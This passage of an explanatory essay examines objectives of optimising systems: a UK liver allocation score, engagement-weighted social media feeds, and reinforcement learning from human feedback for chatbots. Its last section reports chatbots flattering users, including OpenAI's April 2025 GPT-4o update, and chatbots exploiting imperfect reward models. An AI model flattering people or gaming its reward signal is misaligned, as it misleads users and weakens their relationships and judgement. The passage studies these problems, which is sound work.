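| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 13% (first half of the year only) |

In the scheme's favour, one-year losses have stayed below the old level, except in the first pandemic year, even though a smaller share of patients now get a transplant within a year. However, two-year losses have returned almost to their old level, which suggests that some patients are deteriorating later rather than not at all. Transplant rates were also rising before 2018, so part of the early improvement might have happened without the scheme.

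It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to the score. Before 2018, livers went to centres by region, and doctors in each centre chose patients by need. The scheme replaced both practices on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from national sharing, which got livers to very ill patients in poorly served regions. The table doesn't help with the question of age either, because it counts a death at 25 the same as a death at 65.

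### Data, prediction or goal

Perfect predictions would have solved the problem for patients with cancer and corrected any mistake about how long young people survive on the list. But Dev would still rank below Joan, because the five-year limit is part of the goal. The limit was set because data were missing, but better data will not remove it unless somebody also decides to count survival beyond five years.

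It is harder to say whether the limit makes the objective misstated or unsuitable. NHS Blood and Transplant said it wanted more years of life, and a formula that ignores every year after the fifth does not measure that. But the developers had the patient group's warning in 2015, launched the score with the limit in 2018 and kept the limit in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues think the developers may not have realised how large the age effect was, and point out that the developers' 2024 paper discusses the limit without mentioning that it disadvantages younger patients. The objective was probably misstated at first, but the longer its owners keep it after learning what it does, the more it looks like a choice, which people can criticise as unsuitable.

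In April 2025 seven patient groups asked for a review of how the score treats age and for the score to include quality of life on the waiting list. Their joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), includes the account of a patient who received a transplant at 27 and had by then made a plan to end their own life if things got any worse. The score does not measure this suffering, and extending its time limit would not change that. Adding quality of life has risks. Some health services multiply each year gained by a rating of its quality, which can give disabled people lower priority if a transplant would leave their disability unchanged. The patient groups want a narrower measure that covers only how badly people suffer while they wait.

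### A return to need

The groups were responding to an official review of the scheme. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) had invited patients' views for the review that March, and by September the review committee had a draft. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in early adulthood. Its *NLOS* describes the draft's main proposals. The draft recommends a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, along with a public calculator and an appeals process. Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old patient at the centre of the Financial Times investigation, had found that she could not appeal and that her doctors could not override the score.

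Changing the goal from benefit to need would not alone help younger patients. In the Edinburgh figures, the age gap came almost entirely from the estimate of need, so a new score that kept that estimate would still put Joan first. The draft therefore also says the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. UKELD doesn't include age, so a ranking by UKELD alone would treat Dev and Joan equally if their blood results matched. But if older patients die sooner than younger ones at the same UKELD, ignoring age could mean more deaths among them. Narayanan and colleagues would prefer to collect better data, or to keep the predictions and add a constraint on how livers are shared between age groups. Such a constraint would at least require somebody to state openly what a fair share is.

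Until the new scheme has proved fair, PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors have used that freedom to help patients whom the score ranks low. It also complained that adjustments to the present scheme, agreed more than five years earlier, had still not taken effect. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had helped show that the score treated cancer as a reason to expect a longer life.

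## Engagement as the objective of social media feeds

Most large social media platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which is how likely a user is to interact with a post, such as by liking it, replying to it or watching its video. The companies adjust their ranking scores much more often than NHS Blood and Transplant revises its liver score, which has changed only a few times since 2018.

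When someone opens the app, a feed ranker first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely this user is to take each possible action on each post. The ranker multiplies every probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + … + *w*ₙ × P(report).

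This is a weighted sum, like the delivery firm's. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights, some of which are negative.

### Twitter's exchange rates

Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the code did not contain the weights in the engagement formula, because staff change them too often to keep them there. Twitter released the weights separately, and he says no major platform had published its engagement formula before.

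Most of the weights below come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The retweet weight follows from CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, which gives a like half the weight of a retweet.

| Predicted action | Weight | Value in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
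| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −148 |
| Report | −369 | −738 |

CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that one reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the rate in the table. Twitter edited the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

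The weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, not counts of the likes and reports a post has already received, so the last row does not mean that one report cancels 738 likes. If the predicted chance of a report rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the score falls by 0.369, and the predicted chance of a like would have to rise by about 74 percentage points to make up for it.

Suppose the ranker is comparing two posts for one user. For a friend's holiday photo, the model predicts a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. For a sneering post about a politician, it predicts a 5 per cent chance of a like, 6 per cent of a reply and 0.05 per cent of a report, so the post scores 0.025 + 0.81 − 0.185 = 0.65 and ranks first. If the predicted chance of a report were 0.2 per cent, the political post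 would score about 0.10 and the photo would rank first.

Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on a post's score, so a large weight does not necessarily mean that the company values the action highly. If people typically like 5 per cent of the posts they see and reply to 0.2 per cent, likes and replies contribute about equally to the average score, adding 0.025 and 0.027 respectively. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's account of X's code as of August 2026, reports that the code includes this explanation for some of the differences between weights. The weights still affect how individual posts rank against each other, because one extra percentage point of reply probability adds as much to a post's score as 27 extra points of like probability.

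*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* argues that these weights made controversial posts systematically outrank agreeable ones. That does not follow from the weights alone, because the effect depends on which posts people reply to, and they also reply to agreeable ones, such as a friend's news of a new baby.

Narayanan approved of two features of the formula. The heavy penalty for negative feedback let users improve their feeds by telling the algorithm what they did not want. The formula also seemed to leave out whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling, and he thought rewarding pauses would spread trashy material that people can't help staring at.

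### What X has published since

X has since rebuilt its ranker around a model based on Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It published the new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the release notes, quoted in Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X claimed that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. In May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders could run from start to finish.

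A much larger release followed on 13 August. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the release included the parameters that weigh the different signals, but not the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules. X said publishing these systems would help people evade them. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), outside researchers got early access and trained and ran the scoring model themselves.

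*A Like Is Worth 0.5* is based on an AI-assisted reading of this release, so its figures need checking against the code. On that reading, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and people still set the weights by hand. A like is still worth 0.5, but a reply is now worth 5, copying a post's link 20 and a report −234. A reply is now worth 10 likes, down from 27. Time spent looking at a post now counts too, at 0.004 per second, so a predicted minute adds 0.24, about half as much as a like predicted with certainty.

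X then multiplies a post's total score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author. If one author has several posts in the running, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. These multipliers favour familiar accounts and variety, which the weights on likes and replies do not cover.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), because angry replies brought people more of the same. He said X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen, by his estimate, by an order of magnitude (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The blogger found a bonus of 15 in the code, but X adds it to the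 ordinary reply weight, which therefore rises only fourfold, from 5 to 20. The bonus applies only to original posts by people whom the user follows and who follow the user back.

Publishing the weights does not reveal what the model has learned about each user. A critic quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk does not need to have his politics programmed into the feed, because a model trained on attention will learn that anger keeps people on the platform. Testing this claim requires data from real feeds.

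### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried to stop optimising its News Feed for attention alone. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site as a result. The company could not measure how meaningful an interaction was, so it used the number of interactions as a substitute.

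The details became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to regulators and journalists. According to The Wall Street Journal, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without comment earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points according to how closely the people were connected. Before that multiplication, a post with 100 likes and two significant comments would earn 160 points, while a post that started a quarrel and drew 10 likes and twenty significant comments would earn 610.

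Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the algorithm. Staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that the model predicted would set off long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health posts in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it if that meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", which by then referred to the metric.

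The Washington Post reported from the same documents that in 2017 Facebook made each reaction emoji, including the angry face, worth five likes. It cut the angry face to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In 2020 Facebook cut all the emojis to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry face to zero and raised the "love" and "sad" faces to two. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

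A whistleblower chose these documents, and they do not contain everything Facebook knew. But they include the company's own measurements, and the last change is informative because Facebook altered a weight and recorded what happened. The 2018 objective looks misstated when judged by how designers react, since nobody at Facebook had said that a quarrel was a meaningful interaction. It is harder to call the objective misstated in the years when managers had the research and kept the weights.

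### What people do and what they say they want

Defenders of engagement ranking argue that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than what they say. A man may tell a survey that he likes documentaries and then watch quiz shows every night. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and those that people report stated preferences. Behavioural data is also plentiful, whereas few users fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Critics reply that drivers slow down to look at a crash without wanting to see more crashes. They argue that clicks and replies are often reflexes that the person might disown on reflection.

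Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

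The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the algorithm's choices, participants also felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own.

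Twitter's internal experiments showed that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. In a separate study, participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. These ratings weakly support the claim that engagement reflects what users value for tweets in general, but contradict it for political tweets, at least on the first screen of the feed. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

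An alternative to ranking tweets by engagement is to rank them by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then keeping the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets that attacked the other side were about as common as before. A Democrat who wants more jokes about Republicans but not about Democrats will therefore get a calmer feed that confirms what she already thinks. Participants felt no better about their political opponents after reading the simulated feed than after reading the algorithm's.

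Breaking ties differently may avoid this problem. Many tweets had tied scores, and the simulation ordered these at random. When the researchers instead favoured tweets without hostility among those that tied, hostility towards the other side fell sharply and the feed did not tilt towards the reader's own side. This rule adds a judgement about what is good for society to readers' judgements about what they like. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

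A later study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), covered people's values in general. In the autumn of 2024, Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American X users on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include humility and hedonism. They then scored the posts in each user's feeds on the same values. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

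Stanford HAI's summary of the study, that people engage more with content they disagree with, seems too broad. Epstein told 404 Media that the mismatch appeared in replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. Most people liked and reposted things they agreed with. He suspects that the algorithm learns more from replies than from likes and reposts, which would fit the large weight on replies in the 2023 formula. But the study observed feeds without changing them, so it cannot show that the reply weight caused the mismatch. It also found more of this pattern among Democrats than Republicans, and Epstein does not know why.

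*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes a ranker that asks users once how they prioritise Schwartz's values and then scores posts accordingly. Since people hold these values across many situations, their answers should be less impulsive than their judgement of a single post. The ranker could create "value echo chambers", a drawback similar to the one Milli and colleagues found. Epstein calls this prospect scary, though he guesses that many people would say, if asked, that they value seeing a range of views.

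The dispute is only partly about evidence. Better surveys could show how well replying to a post predicts what a user would endorse on reflection, but not how much weight to give the people the post attacks, who may never see it. An engagement score is the wrong measure for a company that wants its users to find their time well spent. It may be accurate for a company that wants them to look at as many advertisements as possible, in which case the complaint is that the aim is unsuitable.

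### Trials of other rankers

An audit can compare what two rankers select, but measuring their effects on people requires an experiment. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no effect on polarization. Later experiments have targeted particular kinds of post.

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's X feeds in the summer of 2024 without X's cooperation. Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and flagged any post with at least four.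 Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment began.

After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, which reduced their exposure to those posts by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts for the treatment group, which increased exposure by 23 per cent. Everyone then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

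People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, but the margins of error were wide, and the warming effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw more hostile posts felt about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale and people who saw fewer felt about 5 points less angry, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

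The team first reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares. Coverage of the version published in *Science* in 2025 describes a small drop in use. People with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. In the earlier analysis, their rate of likes was slightly lower than the control group's. The loss to the platform was therefore probably small, but its exact form is uncertain. The earlier analysis also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts attracted no more than moderate political ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that anger in particular drives clicks.

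Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a longer trial, which William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature*. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the team could write the ranking algorithms. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, it randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta, and the second showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the reach of people who post constantly, ranked posts likely to be toxic lower and favoured those likely to start a constructive conversation.

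The engagement feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, which surprised the researchers. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers used their own engagement ranker, so the figures may not apply to X or Facebook.

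The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports the largest trial. Over six months that included the 2024 election, a browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each person was in a control group or had one of five alternative rankers. One ranker inserted news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views. Another used software to rate the tone of each post, then calculated the post's score as the average of its ratings for "bridging" qualities minus the average for bad ones, such as insults and moral outrage.

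Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Only the two rankers just described had a statistically significant effect on their own, and the trial was too small to show whether the five rankers' effects differed. The trial found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

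The title's claim about engagement needs qualification. Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The organisers do not know why. Two of the three changes are losses, though not large enough to ruin a platform. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, unlike the Bluesky users. The organisers suggest that the rankers needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is depressing. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what people wrote. That expectation is reasonable, but their statement that the effects of an algorithmic change are permanent goes beyond what a six-month trial can show.

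A platform could tolerate losing twenty seconds of use a day but might still prefer not to, since it earns advertising revenue from the time people spend on it and nothing from warmer feelings between Democrats and Republicans. These experiments gave a company that wants attention no reason to change its objective, but they do suggest that changing it would reduce use only slightly.

### Courts and regulators

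American law has made it hard to sue a platform over how it ranks posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users write. The daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting sued, arguing that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the gunman. In February 2025 a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to her case, holding that sorting and arranging posts is part of publishing. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal that October.

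State legislatures have tried to regulate the feeds themselves. A California law bars platforms from giving children personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, and NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to block it. In September 2025 another federal appeals court let most of the law stand. The companies had argued that ranking is a form of speech. The court said that whether it is depends on how each algorithm works, so NetChoice could not have the whole law struck down in advance. But the court blocked a rule that would have made platforms hide like counts from children by default.

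Other plaintiffs have avoided Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. Both companies said they disagreed with the verdict. The case was a test for many similar claims, but the verdict does not decide them. The case also concerned features such as endless scrolling and notifications as much as ranking, so the jury did not rule on any particular set of ranking weights.

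European regulators can address the ranking more directly, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. It also requires them to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders and to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them. In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won an interim ruling from a court in Amsterdam, which ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose such a feed easily on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop switching them back when they reopened the app.

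On 6 February 2026 the European Commission published its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Act. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users' physical and mental health. TikTok rejected the findings and could contest them before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover if it goes against the company. The Commission said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service, for example by phasing out endless scrolling, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender, but it did not specify what the recommender should maximise.

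## Human approval as the objective for chatbots

One alternative to ranking tweets by engagement was to ask people which tweets they wanted to see. Companies that make chatbots similarly ask people which of two answers they prefer. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply to a question about a failing marriage, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to score answers, and trains the chatbot to give answers that score higher.

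### From paired answers to a score

A chatbot starts as a language model that predicts the next word of a text. Developers first train it on good answers written by people or existing models. They then collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask a person, called a rater, to mark the better one in each pair.

To convert these choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write it like this, where *u*(*a*) is the score of answer *a*:

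P(a rater prefers *a* to *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) ÷ [exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))].

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and an answer three points ahead wins 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores would change nothing.

The scores come from a reward model, usually another language model that reads a question and an answer and outputs a number. Its loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If it gave an answer a 73 per cent chance of being picked, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks that answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. Training lowers the average loss over many comparisons, and the reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

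In the last step the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the objective, which in words is:

average reward − *β* × drift from the starting model.

Drift, or KL divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities of giving different answers have moved from those of the starting model. Developers penalise it because the reward model was trained on fairly ordinary answers and may give strange ones absurdly high scores. The number *β* sets how heavily drift counts against approval. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 80 per cent of the time and a flattering one 20 per cent, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. At *β* = 1, the chatbot that does best on the objective flatters 40 per cent of the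 time. At *β* = 0.5 it flatters 65 per cent of the time, and at *β* = 0.1 almost always. The penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from the starting model, whether the change is good or bad.

Under this objective, an answer succeeds if a rater prefers it when reading it. The rater does not find out whether the advice worked, and the other people it affects are not asked. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a rater may choose an answer because it is truer, more cautious, more polite or just shorter, and that training often reduces these reasons to a single signal. A chatbot can therefore score well by pleasing the rater without answering any better. This is roughly how Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy, which usually takes the form of flattery or too much agreement.

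### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

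OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account published on 2 May, it explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

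OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how such a dilution can work. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.86 to 0.66. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer overtakes the frank one once the thumbs signal has more than 40 per cent of the weight, although neither signal has become less accurate.

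OpenAI got good results when it tested the update on mathematics, coding and general chat before the launch, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it mostly checked whether the training had raised approval. Checking a cost-based risk score against costs has the same weakness. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

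OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and take testers' impressions more seriously. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between personalities. It did not say that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a comment in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

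OpenAI's reaction suggests that this objective did not match what the company wanted. Its Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and the company withdrew the model within days. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI, though, and its accounts do not include an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

### What flattery does to users

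The April update was an extreme case, but ordinary chatbots of the period also flattered people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that on average they explicitly endorsed what a user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports.

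Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got the flattering chatbot were 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. Participants in those two also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. People who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

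Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Reward models learn from ratings like these, so a developer who recruited these participants as raters would probably train a chatbot to flatter. Asking people what they want helps less here than it did on Twitter, because flattery is pleasant to read and any harm comes later or affects somebody else.

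The size of the effects is harder to interpret because the comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups may therefore be due as much to the criticism as to the flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Blame differs from willingness to apologise, so this result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, but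 it does suggest caution about their larger figures.

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. That is plausible, but the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered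 satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure.

In another of their experiments, 500 people talked to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

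These results raise a problem for OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Over the three weeks, people consistently found the flattering chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better understood by it as time went on. The sign of harm appeared only when the researchers asked about other people. Asking users later might therefore not remove the bias if the question is about the chatbot.

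Neither study measures how much the chatbots of late 2026 flatter. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the October preprint of the *Science* paper, already covered 11 models, including GPT-4o, so the published rates describe chatbots at least a year old. Ibrahim and colleagues told their chatbot to flatter, so their results concern the effects of flattery, not how common it is.

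### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

Even if raters were immune to flattery, a reward model would only approximate their judgement, and training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings at every stage would have been expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model rose, levelled off and eventually fell.

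The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and his co-authors found that the large model's score roughly followed the curve

true score = *d* × (*p* − *q* × *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the drift, and *p* and *q* are constants that depend on the reward model. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5, and by the time *d* reaches 10 the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. This is Goodhart's law again, but with a curve that shows roughly when a proxy stops being useful.

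Developers often try to correct specific biases in a reward model. Reward models tend to overrate long answers, for example, so a developer may subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues show that such a correction can make other faults worse. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the scores of a published reward model, minus a fixed penalty for each token. Under the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent.

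The chatbot's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length of its answers would have reported a success. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which suggests the penalty was the cause. A likely explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so leaving out doubt both reduces the penalty and raises the score. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

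Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and flattery. Among 14,375 answers that eight models gave to posts from the same Reddit forum, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length might therefore encourage a chatbot to flatter, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always show whether a bias has been removed or only moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training changes which answers the chatbot gives, and the new ones may have faults that are rare in the test set. Developers therefore need to optimise against the corrected reward model and check the resulting answers for several biases. None of the 30 published papers on such corrections that the team reviewed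 reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. For five of them, there was evidence that the correction had made answers worse in at least one setting.

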